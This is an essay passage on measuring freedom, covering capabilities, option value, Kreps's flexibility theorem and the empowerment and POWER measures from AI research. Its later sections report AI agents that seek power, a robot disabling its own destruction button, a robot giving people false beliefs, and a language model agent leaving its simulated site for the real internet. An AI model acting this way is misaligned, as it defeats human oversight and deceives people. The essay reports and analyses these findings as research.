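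Under that solution, however, if no reasonable person would choose a censored newspaper and a country has only censored ones, a choice of ten gives no more freedom than a choice of one. Romero-Medina suggests breaking such ties by removing the top options from every reasonable person's ranking and counting again. But the same procedure would rank three ways to die above two, and Romero-Medina had argued that those sets should tie.

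Costella objects more generally that nobody agrees on what makes a preference reasonable. The philosopher Constanze Binder tries to avoid this dispute by deriving reasonable preferences from each person's deeper values or identities. Costella replies that people may not know how each of their values ranks every option, and that outsiders would find this hard to discover.

Her own solution keeps people's actual preferences but changes which options count. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she argues that we have reason to want alternatives partly because rejecting them is one way to express what we care about. An alternative contributes to self-expression if the person can compare it with her best option, isn't indifferent between the two, and has at least one concern on which the alternative is not worse. A violent death normally fails the last condition because it is worse on everything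 the person cares about.

Being a doctor still passes the test after Bob has adapted, because some of his concerns still favour medicine. Costella reviews several accounts of adaptive preferences and finds that on all of them, each of Bob's concerns ranks the two jobs as it did before. On the philosopher Ben Colburn's account, for example, Bob changes only which aspects of the jobs he prioritises. Whether we use his old preferences or his new ones, his set of options scores 2 without the ban and 1 with it, so the ban makes him less free.

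The reply works for people who keep some trace of the old desire. Costella acknowledges that it doesn't cover deeper adaptation, as when a woman in a conservative society judges a miniskirt worse than a long dress by every standard her upbringing has given her. She treats this as a separate phenomenon, but Berlin's slave may well be such a case. Indifference is also a problem, because someone who trains himself not to care either way could still become freer by this measure. If Bob came to regard medicine and farming as equally good, being a doctor would fail the second condition, and banning it would no longer reduce his score.

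### Is it still freedom?

Carter's argument against including value in the measure of freedom applies to capability even if the problem of changing wants can be solved. If one set of options offers more freedom than another only because it contains better lives, then freedom is the same thing as well-being, and it no longer has non-specific value, meaning value apart from that of the particular things a person is free to do.

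The objection succeeds against the indirect utility rule, which scores a set by the value of its best option and nothing else. It also has some force against the way Sen uses data. In 1984 South Africa had a national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years. Sen concludes that South Africa gave its people much less freedom to live long. He acknowledges that life expectancy measures achievement, but defends it as a guide to freedom on the grounds that almost everyone who can live longer chooses to. An economist interested only in well-being could have used the same figures to reach the same ranking. (Silva-Leander notes that most applied work on capabilities still measures what people achieve.)

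Agency freedom is harder to reduce to well-being. Reporting the machinery does nothing for Mira's own life, so a measure that gives weight to that option isn't measuring how well her life could go. Carter could reply that it measures the value of her goals instead, and that "freedom" is therefore still a name for something else.

The comparison between fasting and starving is therefore important, and both sides can use it. For Sen, it shows that an option matters even when nobody takes it. Carter can point out that the two people differ because one of them could have eaten, a fact we can state without valuing eating. But the value of the alternative also matters. Someone who goes hungry beside a loaf he knows is poisoned could also eat something, and nobody would say he is fasting.

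## Flexibility: keeping options open under uncertainty

Someone who fasts beside a full larder has an alternative that she doesn't take, and Sen and Carter give different accounts of why it matters. A more practical answer is that she might change her mind. Foster gives the example of Jill, a new graduate choosing a career. The indirect utility rule values a set of options at the worth of its best member, so if Jill is certain to prefer civil engineering to teaching, being able to teach adds no value. But if she might come to prefer teaching, having both careers open protects her whichever way her preferences turn out, so even the career she ends up not choosing is worth something to her today.

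### A park for people who may never visit

Economists first argued about the value of keeping options open over parks. In *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, Weisbrod (1964) imagined a private park with something unique in it, such as giant sequoias. The owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay, and still loses money. By the usual accounting the park should close, because it costs more to run than it is worth to its visitors. But some people who aren't visiting now would pay a little to be able to visit later, and the owner has no way to charge them. Suppose visitors pay £20,000 a year, upkeep costs £25,000, and 10,000 other people would each pay £1 a year to keep the option of visiting. The park is then worth £30,000 a year and should stay open. Weisbrod counts the £1 even from people who never go.

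In principle, this "option demand" exists for every good. Weisbrod thought it significant only when people buy rarely and unpredictably and restarting production would be very expensive, which is why nobody pays to preserve the option of buying bread. Long, an early critic, argued that option value was an unrecognized form of consumer's surplus, the gap between what buyers would pay and what they do pay. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, reply that the two are identical only for someone who is certain to buy. They add that someone certain never to want a visit would pay nothing for the option, however likely the park was to close. They therefore consider uncertainty about one's own future demand the critical condition.

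### Choices that nobody can undo

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, working separately the same year, studied irreversible decisions that the decision maker would understand better by waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest case, in which someone can develop a tract of land now, develop it later or leave it alone, and development is permanent.

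Suppose the owner of a forest can clear it and farm the land, which would bring in 60 in each of two periods. If the forest is left standing, it is worth 20 in the first period and either 150 or 10 in the second, with equal probability, depending on whether its plants turn out to have medical uses. The owner will know which by the second period. Clearing the forest now is worth 60 + 60 = 120, while committing now to preserve it for good is worth 20 + 80 = 100 on average. Waiting is worth more than either, because the owner gets 20 in the first period, then keeps the forest if it is worth 150 and clears it for 60 if it isn't, which averages 20 + 75 + 30 = 125.

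Fisher's option value is the gain from making the second-period decision after learning the facts instead of before:

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

Here P and D are the second-period values of preservation and development, and E is the average over what might happen. In the example, the formula gives 105 − 80 = 25. The result can't be negative, because picking the better use in each case never does worse on average than picking one use for both. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses a narrower definition, the gain from waiting over the best immediate commitment, which here is only 125 − 120 = 5. Neither figure depends on the owner disliking risk, whereas Weisbrod's concept, as later economists formalised it, depends on attitudes to risk and can be negative.

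If the decision could be reversed, or if there were nothing to learn, the owner would gain nothing by waiting. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain benefits with their averages, which leaves out the value of learning.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. The OECD chapter describes work by Bulte and colleagues on forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified some extra conservation but mattered less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. It also describes a small survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents implicitly required compensation for committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more, and that compensation was over 75% of their average willingness to pay.

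### Kreps's theorem

The forest's owner is uncertain about the forest, whereas Jill is uncertain about herself. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone like Jill, who chooses between option sets now and will choose a single option from her set later. There are finitely many options, and she can rank all the sets consistently. The symbols ≿ and ~ now compare how much she likes two sets, not how much freedom they offer. Kreps adds two axioms:

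- If A contains every member of B, then A ≿ B.
- If A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C for every set C. Options that add nothing to a set still add nothing after the set grows.

The indirect utility rule satisfies both, but it also implies that combining two sets is never better than having the better of the two. Kreps drops that restriction. He proves that a ranking satisfies the two axioms if and only if there is a finite list S of possible future tastes, and a number U(x, s) for the worth of each option x under each taste s, such that the ranking orders sets by

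V(A) = Σ max U(x, s),

where the maximum is over the options x in A and the sum is over the tastes s in S. The value of a set is the sum, over possible tastes, of what its best member is worth under each taste.

We can construct a person's possible future tastes from her ranking of sets, without asking her about them. We take any set, add every option that would contribute nothing to it, and call the result F. We then define a taste that every option outside F satisfies and no option inside F does. A set scores on this taste if it contains at least one option outside F. We do this for every possible F and, starting with the sets she likes most and working down, choose how much each taste counts so that the total scores reproduce her ranking exactly. The theorem therefore shows that she ranks sets as if she might later have these tastes, but not that she really might. Nehring (1999), who gives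 a simple proof of the result, suggests that a preference for flexibility may reflect contingencies that people expect but cannot specify in advance.

Two familiar rules are special cases of V. With a single taste, V is the indirect utility rule. If there is one taste for each option, and each taste assigns 1 to its own option and 0 to all others, V(A) is the number of options in A. So counting options is the right rule for someone who expects to value only one option but has no idea which.

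Kreps's first axiom fails for people who want to avoid temptation. It can also fail when the uncertainty is about the options rather than the tastes. Arlegi and Dimitrov (2005), in *On freedom, lack of information and the preference for easy choices*, mention restaurant menus with too many dishes. Under one of their rules, each option the diner knows enough about adds 1 to a menu's score and each unfamiliar one subtracts 1, so a longer menu can be worse. Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, relaxes both of Kreps's axioms and still obtains an additive formula, so the sum in Kreps's formula doesn't depend on them. The axioms ensure that every taste in the sum counts positively.

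### Mira's two tastes

Suppose each of Mira's four plans is certain to succeed and she faces no threat of eviction. She is equally likely to end up wanting security or a vocation, and she will learn which before she has to choose.

| Taste | Present job (K) | Next town (T) | Nursing (N) | Reporting (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Vocation | 3 | 5 | 10 | 6 |

Since the tastes are equally likely, we can average the best values instead of adding them, which halves every total without changing the ranking. {K} is worth (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5, and {K, T} is worth (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5. {K, N} and the full set are each worth 10, because both contain her favourite plan under either taste. The job in the next town therefore adds 1 to {K} and nothing to {K, N}, whereas under the cardinality rule it would add the same amount to both.

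If Mira had to commit today, her best plan would be nursing, which is worth 7 on average. By deciding later, she gets 10. The difference of 3 is Fisher's option value again, except that the uncertainty is about her tastes rather than the forest's plants.

How much Mira loses when someone takes away an option depends on what other options she has. R adds nothing to {K, T, N}, so a threat that removed it would leave her score at 10. If the nursing school closed, R would add 0.5 to {K, T}, because reporting would then be her best option if she had a sense of vocation.

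How much an option adds also depends on when Mira finds out what she wants. Sen draws attention to this timing, and Foster discusses an example of Sen's in which a safe option matters only to someone who has to choose before her preferences become clear. Mira's safe option is T, the job in the next town, which is never worth less than 5. Nursing could be worth only 4 and her present job only 3. T adds nothing to {K, N} if she can wait until she knows her taste. But if she had to choose before then and wanted to guard against the worst case, she would pick T.

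### Comparing sets without probabilities

Mira may have no good reason to think that her two tastes are equally likely. *Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster 2010, dating from 1993) avoids the need for probabilities by comparing sets under each possible preference separately. Set A gives at least as much effective freedom as set B if, under every preference the agent might turn out to have, the best member of A is at least as good as the best member of B. A gives strictly more if its best member is also better than B's under at least one of those preferences.

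For Mira, {K, N} beats {T, R}, by 10 to 8 under the first taste and by 10 to 6 under the second. The ranking can't compare {K, T} with {N}, because the two tastes order them differently. But it can still rank some menus when the preferences are complete opposites. Foster imagines Kamala, a Bollywood fan who on some nights wants dancing and no fights, and on others fights and no dancing. Her two moods rank four films in exactly opposite orders. A choice between the two films at the extremes still beats a choice between the two in the middle in either mood, because it always includes her favorite.

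The more preferences are possible, the fewer pairs of sets effective freedom ranks. Mira's four plans form 15 sets, which make 105 pairs. If her taste is known, effective freedom is the indirect utility rule and ranks all 105. With her two possible tastes, it ranks 79. If she might have any of the 24 strict orderings of the plans, it ranks only the 50 pairs in which one set contains the other. It then becomes set inclusion, the most cautious ranking in which extra options never make a set worse, because if B contains an option that A lacks, some possible ordering puts that option first, and under that ordering A is worse than B.

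Foster fills the gaps by counting the options in a set plus any outside options that the set makes redundant. An outside option is redundant if, under each possible preference, the set contains an option at least as good. {K, N} scores 4 because it makes both T and R redundant, while {K, T} scores 2. With one known preference, this count ranks sets the same way as the indirect utility rule. If every ordering is possible, no outside option is redundant, so the count is the same as the cardinality rule.

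### Adding probabilities

Arrow wanted a ranking with no gaps, since he thought that a concept of freedom without one would have no practical use. In 1995 he proposed the measure

U(A) = p₁u₁(A) + … + pₘuₘ(A),

where pⱼ is the probability of preference j and uⱼ(A) is what the best member of A is worth under it. Mira's 7.5 and 10 are values of this measure. More than a decade later, Arrow (2006), in *Freedom and Social Choice*, still "mildly" supported the flexibility interpretation of freedom.

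Foster makes Arrow's measure rank sets as counting does by assuming that every ordering of the options is equally likely and that an option's worth under each ordering is the number of options it beats or equals. The first assumption isn't enough on its own. Under both, sets of the same size tie by symmetry, and an extra option always helps because it might be the best in the set. The values still differ from a count, because each extra option adds less than the one before. With four options in all, sets of one, two, three and four members are worth 2.5, 3.33, 3.75 and 4, so the second option adds 0.83 and the fourth adds 0.25. Foster regards the conditions as a sign of how unrealistic the assumptions behind counting are.

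Discrete choice theory, which economists use to model decisions such as whether to drive or take the bus, supplies a version that is easier to apply. Each option x has an average worth v(x) plus a random term that the observer can't see. If the random terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, then the expected worth of the best option in A is, up to a constant,

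L(A) = (1/μ) ln Σ exp(μv(x)),

where the sum is over the options in A, and μ is larger when the random terms are smaller. This is the log-sum. Transport economists use it to put a value on new routes and services, and Erlander (2005), in *Welfare, freedom of choice and composite utility in the logit model*, connects it with freedom of choice.

When μ is very large, the log-sum is close to the average worth of the best option, in line with the indirect utility rule. If n options all have the same average worth v, it equals v + (ln n)/μ, so it rises more and more slowly as n grows. Mira's plans have average worths of 6.5, 6.5, 7 and 4. With μ = 1, {K, N} scores 7.47, adding T raises this to 7.79, and adding R as well raises it to 7.82. T added nothing to {K, N} before, but it does now because independent random terms give every option some chance of being the best. This is an improvement only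 if Mira really might come to like T best.

### What the uncertainty has to do

Arrow's measure can be sensitive to the probabilities. {K, T} beats {N} by 7.5 to 7 when Mira's tastes are equally likely, but the order reverses if the chance that she will want security falls below 5/11, or about 45%. It also reverses if we keep the chances equal and double all the numbers for the vocation taste. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, explains that standard models of this kind can't separate tastes from beliefs about them. If Mira works hard to keep nursing open, she may think she is likely to want a vocation, or that this is unlikely but very important if it happens. Sadowski's remedy is to let her choice between sets vary with objective circumstances, which gives an observer more evidence.

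Effective freedom avoids the problem because, as Foster points out, its comparisons are exactly those that hold for every assignment of probabilities. But it leaves 26 of Mira's 105 pairs unranked. It also requires a list of the preferences she might have, and if that list is broad enough, the measure reduces to set inclusion.

A deeper worry is that flexibility makes the value of freedom purely instrumental. Suppose an official could predict Mira's taste perfectly and assigned her to her present job or to nursing accordingly. She would have no choice, yet she would always get a plan worth 10. Foster's ranking likewise doesn't depend on whether the preference is settled by nature, the person herself or, in his example, her mother. He accepts this because he is measuring only opportunity, not the process of choosing. For Carter, though, uncertainty about future aims was just one of several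 reasons to value freedom. The official's predictions would address that reason but not his others, such as the value of running one's own life and making one's own mistakes.

The view is weakest for someone who knows what she wants. If Mira is certain to want security, {K} and the full set are both worth 10, so by this measure she would lose nothing if the nursing school closed. Without uncertainty, the view has the same fault that Sen found in the indirect utility rule.

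One reply is that people are often wrong about their future tastes. If Mira feels certain but has an even chance of wanting a vocation, losing the nursing school would reduce the average worth of her set from 10 to 8. But the measure must then use an observer's probabilities instead of hers, and it still fails for anyone whose certainty is justified. The other reply is to include tastes that she could reasonably have had, as Pattanaik and Xu do, whether or not she might still acquire them. That would restore nursing's value but abandon the original argument, because an option she is sure never to want can't be insurance against a change of mind.

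## Control: how far an agent's actions determine what happens

The flexibility measures treated each of Mira's plans as certain to succeed, but a measure of her agency also has to account for plans that may fail. Researchers who design robots and software agents have defined this part of agency most exactly, because a machine meant to keep someone's options open needs a number it can calculate. Some of their measures track how much an agent's actions determine later events, whatever the agent wants. Others combine how well the agent could do at many possible goals.

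### Influence in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005. It builds on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a draw from four equally likely outcomes has two, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to settle it. If each outcome s has probability p(s), the entropy is

H(S) = Σ p(s) log₂(1/p(s)).

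Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an observer doesn't know which plan Mira will choose. H(S) is the observer's uncertainty about how her year will end, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after the observer learns her choice A. The difference between them,

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

is how much her choice settles. It is zero for tomorrow's sunrise.

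This figure depends on how often she would choose each plan. Empowerment removes that dependence by taking the largest value that any set of choice probabilities could produce. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, here the one from an agent's actions to the later states of its world. The agent does not have to follow the probabilities that produce the maximum. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe the result as a combined measure of how much an agent affects its surroundings and how much of that effect it can perceive.

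Taking the maximum stops duplicate actions from distorting the measure. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picked at random, it would almost always produce that effect, and the mutual information would be less than 0.1 bits. Its empowerment is one bit, because it can choose between two different effects.

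If Mira's four plans are certain and lead to four different outcomes, learning her choice removes all uncertainty about the outcome. This reduction in uncertainty is largest when she chooses each plan with probability 1/4, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Now suppose nursing (N) succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves her in her present job (K). An observer who finds her still at the factory can't tell whether she chose K or tried N and failed. The reduction is now largest when she chooses the job in the next town (T) and reporting (R) with probability 4/13 each, K with 3/13 and N with 2/13. The entropy of the outcome is 1.854 bits. Learning her choice leaves an average of 0.154 bits, because there is a 2/13 chance that she chose N, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Her empowerment is the difference, log₂ 3.25 ≈ 1.70 bits.

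Raising 2 to the power of an empowerment figure gives an effective number of options, which here is 3.25. The risky plan succeeds half the time but adds only a quarter of an option to the other three. With a 90% chance of success, it would add about 0.70.

Mira's empowerment falls because different plans can lead to the same outcome, not because a plan can fail. If a failed application left her with a small debt, her plan could be identified from any outcome. Her empowerment would then be 2 bits again, even though she would be no more likely to become a nurse.

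### The best outcome, averaged over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward for each state of the world. Their measure, POWER, is the average, over many possible sets of rewards, of the most that the agent could obtain:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

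V* is the total reward from acting as well as possible from state s onwards, with each later step discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

When an agent picks a final outcome and stays there, POWER is the average reward of its best available outcome. If the rewards are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the best of n outcomes is worth n/(n + 1) on average. POWER is therefore 1/2 with one reachable outcome, 2/3 with two, 3/4 with three and 4/5 with four. These values are one fifth of those that Arrow's measure gave under Foster's assumptions. POWER has the same form as Arrow's measure, with random rewards in place of tastes.

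Mira's POWER is 3/4 without nursing and 4/5 if nursing is certain. If trying for nursing leaves her in K half the time, the attempt is worth the average of the rewards for nursing and K, and she would prefer trying to K whenever nursing had the higher reward. Her POWER is then about 0.765, a little under a third of the gain she would get if nursing were certain.

A state's POWER depends on which goals are considered possible and how likely each is. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only possible goal is to be in a certain state, that state has the greatest POWER, even if the agent can never leave it. They use the measure mainly to study the behaviour of artificial agents. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most sets of rewards make it optimal to keep options open, and that these environments include many in which someone can shut the agent down. When measuring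 a person's agency, assuming independent uniform rewards is as unrealistic as the similar assumption behind counting.

### Influence without success

Empowerment is easy to apply because it requires no list of goals, but it can be high even when an agent's control is useless. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) give an example in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. A person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot decides what her controls do. In the first setting, she can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each move, but the switches have no effect on her goals, which are out of reach. She can produce 8³ = 512 different histories, so her empowerment is 9 bits. In the second setting, the switches are frozen and she can reach any of the four goals for certain. Only 13 histories are possible, because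 she can reach one of the four goals at one of three moves or do nothing. Her empowerment is then 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximised empowerment would choose the first setting, where she can reach none of her goals.

Influence over the things she cares about isn't enough either. In a second case, the person has two goals. She achieves whichever she pursues 90% of the time, and otherwise achieves neither. If the controls are swapped, so that pursuing either goal produces the other, an observer could still learn 0.9 bits about her aim from the result, the same as before, but she never gets what she wants. If she discovered the swap, she could undo it by asking for the opposite. Empowerment is the same whether or not the agent knows which action leads where, so it measures influence without foresight.

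Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how much this matters in environments not designed to cause trouble. They simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 starting states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and no controls were swapped. The rank correlation between empowerment and a score based on attaining goals averaged only 0.58. They also scored each state by how much someone could learn about the person's goal from its outcomes. The state with the most empowerment scored highest on this measure in 57.8% of the environments.

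The alternative is to measure attainment directly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, estimate the probability V(g) that a person would achieve each possible goal g if she pursued it, and define her power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more. The suggested value is ζ = 2. A choice between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, has a sum of 4 × (1/2)² = 1. Mira's sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + (1/2)² = 3.25, which matches her empowerment only by coincidence. If her chance of success at nursing were 90%, the sum would be 3.81, while empowerment would give 3.70 effective options. If her chance stayed at 50% but failure left her with a debt that nobody would want as a goal, the sum would still be 3.25.

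The later paper *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the form of this measure from axioms, as Pattanaik and Xu did for counting. Relabelling the goals must not change the measured power, unreachable goals must add nothing, and shifting some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power. Another axiom requires the power from two unrelated sets of choices to add up, which leads to the logarithm. For example, four jobs and three hobbies make twelve combinations, and log₂ 12 = log₂ 4 + log₂ 3.

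Attainment is also a flawed measure, because a person's goal may come about whatever she does. If goals can overlap, as the 2026 axioms allow, the goal that the sun rises tomorrow adds almost as much to the sum as a goal that depends entirely on Mira. The 2025 paper recommends a list of goals such that every possible course of events fulfils exactly one of them. With such a list, someone with no influence over a fully predictable world has a power of 0 bits, as she should.

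The attainment measure also depends on how well people choose, so having more options can reduce their power. Heitzig and Potham model a person who is e^β times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option. By their measure, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, but she would get the one she wants only 53% of the time. With ten options, she would get it 69% of the time, and her effective number of options would fall only from 5.3 to 4.8. Most people would probably prefer ten, which suggests that ζ = 2 still gives too little weight to reliability.

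### Assistants that widen a person's options

A machine usually helps someone by working out what they want, but it can instead try to increase what they are able to do, which requires no guess about their goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in a simulated grid. A simulated person was trapped by blocks that only the assistant could move, and was trying to reach a square that the assistant didn't know. One version of the assistant inferred the goal from the person's movements. Another maximised the person's empowerment, which the researchers estimated by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. They ran 100 trials with random goals. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

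| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither of them true | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Inference worked best when the list of goals was short and correct. When it wasn't, the assistant sometimes put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither made further progress. The empowerment version avoided this problem but took longer. Du and colleagues also tested real players on a spacecraft-landing game. Empowerment was too slow to calculate there, so the assistant maximised a rough substitute, the variance of the states the craft might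 end up in. The assistant learned to stabilise the craft, and the players landed successfully more often.

Later work made the calculation practical in larger settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Vivek Myers and colleagues, 2024) trains neural networks to estimate a related quantity. It also shows that if rewards are spread evenly over the possible states, this quantity sets a lower limit on the average reward a person can expect. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming. Its assistant writes the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, then stops. The programmer still makes the design decisions but doesn't have to write the routine code.

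Heitzig and Potham tested their measure in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. A robot in the grid had no information about her goal except that it could be any open square. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of her way.

They also work out what such a robot would do in several imagined situations. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time, it should ask for confirmation once before doing anything irreversible. Asking raises the discounted chance that a person gets what she intended from 0.89 to 0.96, according to the formula in their 2026 paper. The robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because losing it permanently would make them less able to reach their goals. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them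 coordinate. An assistant that maximises a person's options may therefore deceive her, or deny her one option to preserve the others.

### Helping one person at another's expense

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander, which the other grid experiments lacked. In their small simulated grids, an assistant moved boxes to help a user. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random.

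| What the assistant could do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained to infer user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The last row shows that the effect depends on the assistant's objective as well as its abilities. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant trying to infer the user's goal freezes the bystander because it treats the bystander's movements as interference. An empowerment-based assistant has less reason to do this, because its calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

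The figures also depend on comparing the trained assistant with a random one. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, even though the bystander was no worse off than with no assistant.

One remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less. It is also unclear why both people's empowerment should have equal weight.

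Heitzig and Potham's measure gives more weight to changes in power for people who have little of it. In the simplest version, a person with W bits of power contributes −2^(−W) to the total. Reducing someone from 1 bit to 0 changes her contribution from −0.5 to −1. Another person who starts with 1 bit can raise the total by less than 0.5, however powerful he becomes, so his gain can never make up for her loss. Large enough gains to two such people could, so the rule can still allow someone to lose her last choice if enough others benefit.

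### Estimating control from behaviour

Yang and colleagues, like Myers, use *effective empowerment*, which is the mutual information between actions and later states under the agent's actual behaviour. It leaves out the search for a maximum, so it measures how people use their options rather than the options themselves. If Mira were certain to keep her job, her action would carry no information and her effective empowerment would be 0, however many other plans were open to her. The contented slave would score 0 for the same reason, and would still score 0 after being freed if he never changed his habits.

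Empowerment is better suited to testing what an artificial agent can do. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate it from records of language model agents, without using information about the agents' goals. In simple games where they could calculate empowerment exactly, the estimates were close to the true values, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When four models carried out tasks on simulated websites, agents with higher estimated empowerment tended to do better on three of the four kinds of site.

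In a further test, agents had to find a hidden password before they could manage an online shop. Entering valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and invalid attempts scored −0.094. (Estimates of mutual information can fall below zero, although the true value can't.) The method identified, without any labels, the step that gave the agent control of the shop. Such monitoring could show when an agent gains more access than anyone intended.

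The failures resemble the switchboard case. One model left the simulated discussion site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts. It scored high because it reached many different pages, but it did badly at its tasks. On some customer-service tasks that every model nearly always failed, the smallest models scored highest because they invented invalid commands that produced varied error messages.

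### When a system can change what people want

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that machines should protect human agency directly instead of only doing what people intend. They start from the claim that people's surroundings partly shape their intentions. A powerful system is part of those surroundings, so it can satisfy people either by achieving what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to achieve. People may not notice the change, because they can still feel in control after they have lost it. As evidence, the paper cites psychological experiments in which subliminal cues gave people a false sense of having caused an event. People's options can shrink in this way even if the system doesn't seek power and wasn't designed to manipulate anyone.

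They illustrate the danger by simulating people who receive recommendations from truthful systems that never coerce them. The simulated people's values changed drastically even when the system's influence was one or two orders of magnitude weaker than other influences. This shows that small pressures can accumulate under the model's assumptions, but not how quickly they do so in real life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence from real conversations with AI assistants. Only a small percentage were severely disempowering, but so many people use the assistants that thousands of potentially disempowering conversations take place every day.

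One reply to Mitelut and colleagues is that people already intend to keep their agency, so a system that followed their intentions properly would preserve it. They answer that this intention can be changed like any other, so agency needs its own term in the system's objective. Measures of control over a fixed set of outcomes have the advantage that they don't depend on what a person wants. If a recommender persuaded Mira to want only her present job, she would count as more satisfied. Her empowerment would still be 2 bits, so a system that maximised empowerment would gain nothing by narrowing her wants.

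The formula that Mitelut and colleagues propose is less secure. They give each goal a value f that reflects how much it contributes to well-being and how achievable it is, and define agency as the sum of these values. To stop gains on some goals from justifying the complete loss of others, they multiply the new value of any goal that has become less valuable by a penalty factor. But a goal that a person has lost completely has a value of 0, which multiplication cannot change, so the penalty has no effect in the case it is meant to prevent. Subtracting an amount proportional to each fall in value would avoid this problem. The sum also covers only goals that promote well-being, so it is closer to Sen's well-being freedom than to a measure of influence alone.

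### Horizon, description and threats

How much control an agent has depends on how far ahead we look. A day after Mira makes her choice, she may be in the same room whichever plan she chose, so her empowerment over that day would be close to 0. Over a year it is 2 bits, and over ten years it could be much larger, because each plan leads to further choices. The definition doesn't set a time horizon, so researchers choose one to suit the problem. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), a simulated agent looks five steps ahead because that lets it consider entering other rooms while keeping the calculation manageable.

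Mira's empowerment also depends on what counts as a different state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" in the definition, which selects the parts of the world that the agent seeks to control. Suppose the employer in the next town lets new staff choose among 13 lockers. If the sensor includes the locker, T becomes 13 outcomes, which makes 16 with K, N and R. If every plan is certain to succeed, Mira's empowerment then doubles from 2 bits to 4. It stays at 2 bits if the sensor leaves the locker out. Empowerment gives every distinguishable outcome the same weight, so someone has to decide beforehand which differences matter. Choosing the goals for POWER or for Heitzig and Potham's measure involves the same decision.

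Threats are harder for these measures to detect. Suppose the employer is certain to evict Mira if she reports the machinery. Reporting now ends with her losing her home, but her four plans still lead with certainty to four different endings, so her empowerment over the year is still 2 bits. Her POWER is also still 4/5 if the rewards are independent, since losing a home is then as likely to be rewarding as keeping one.

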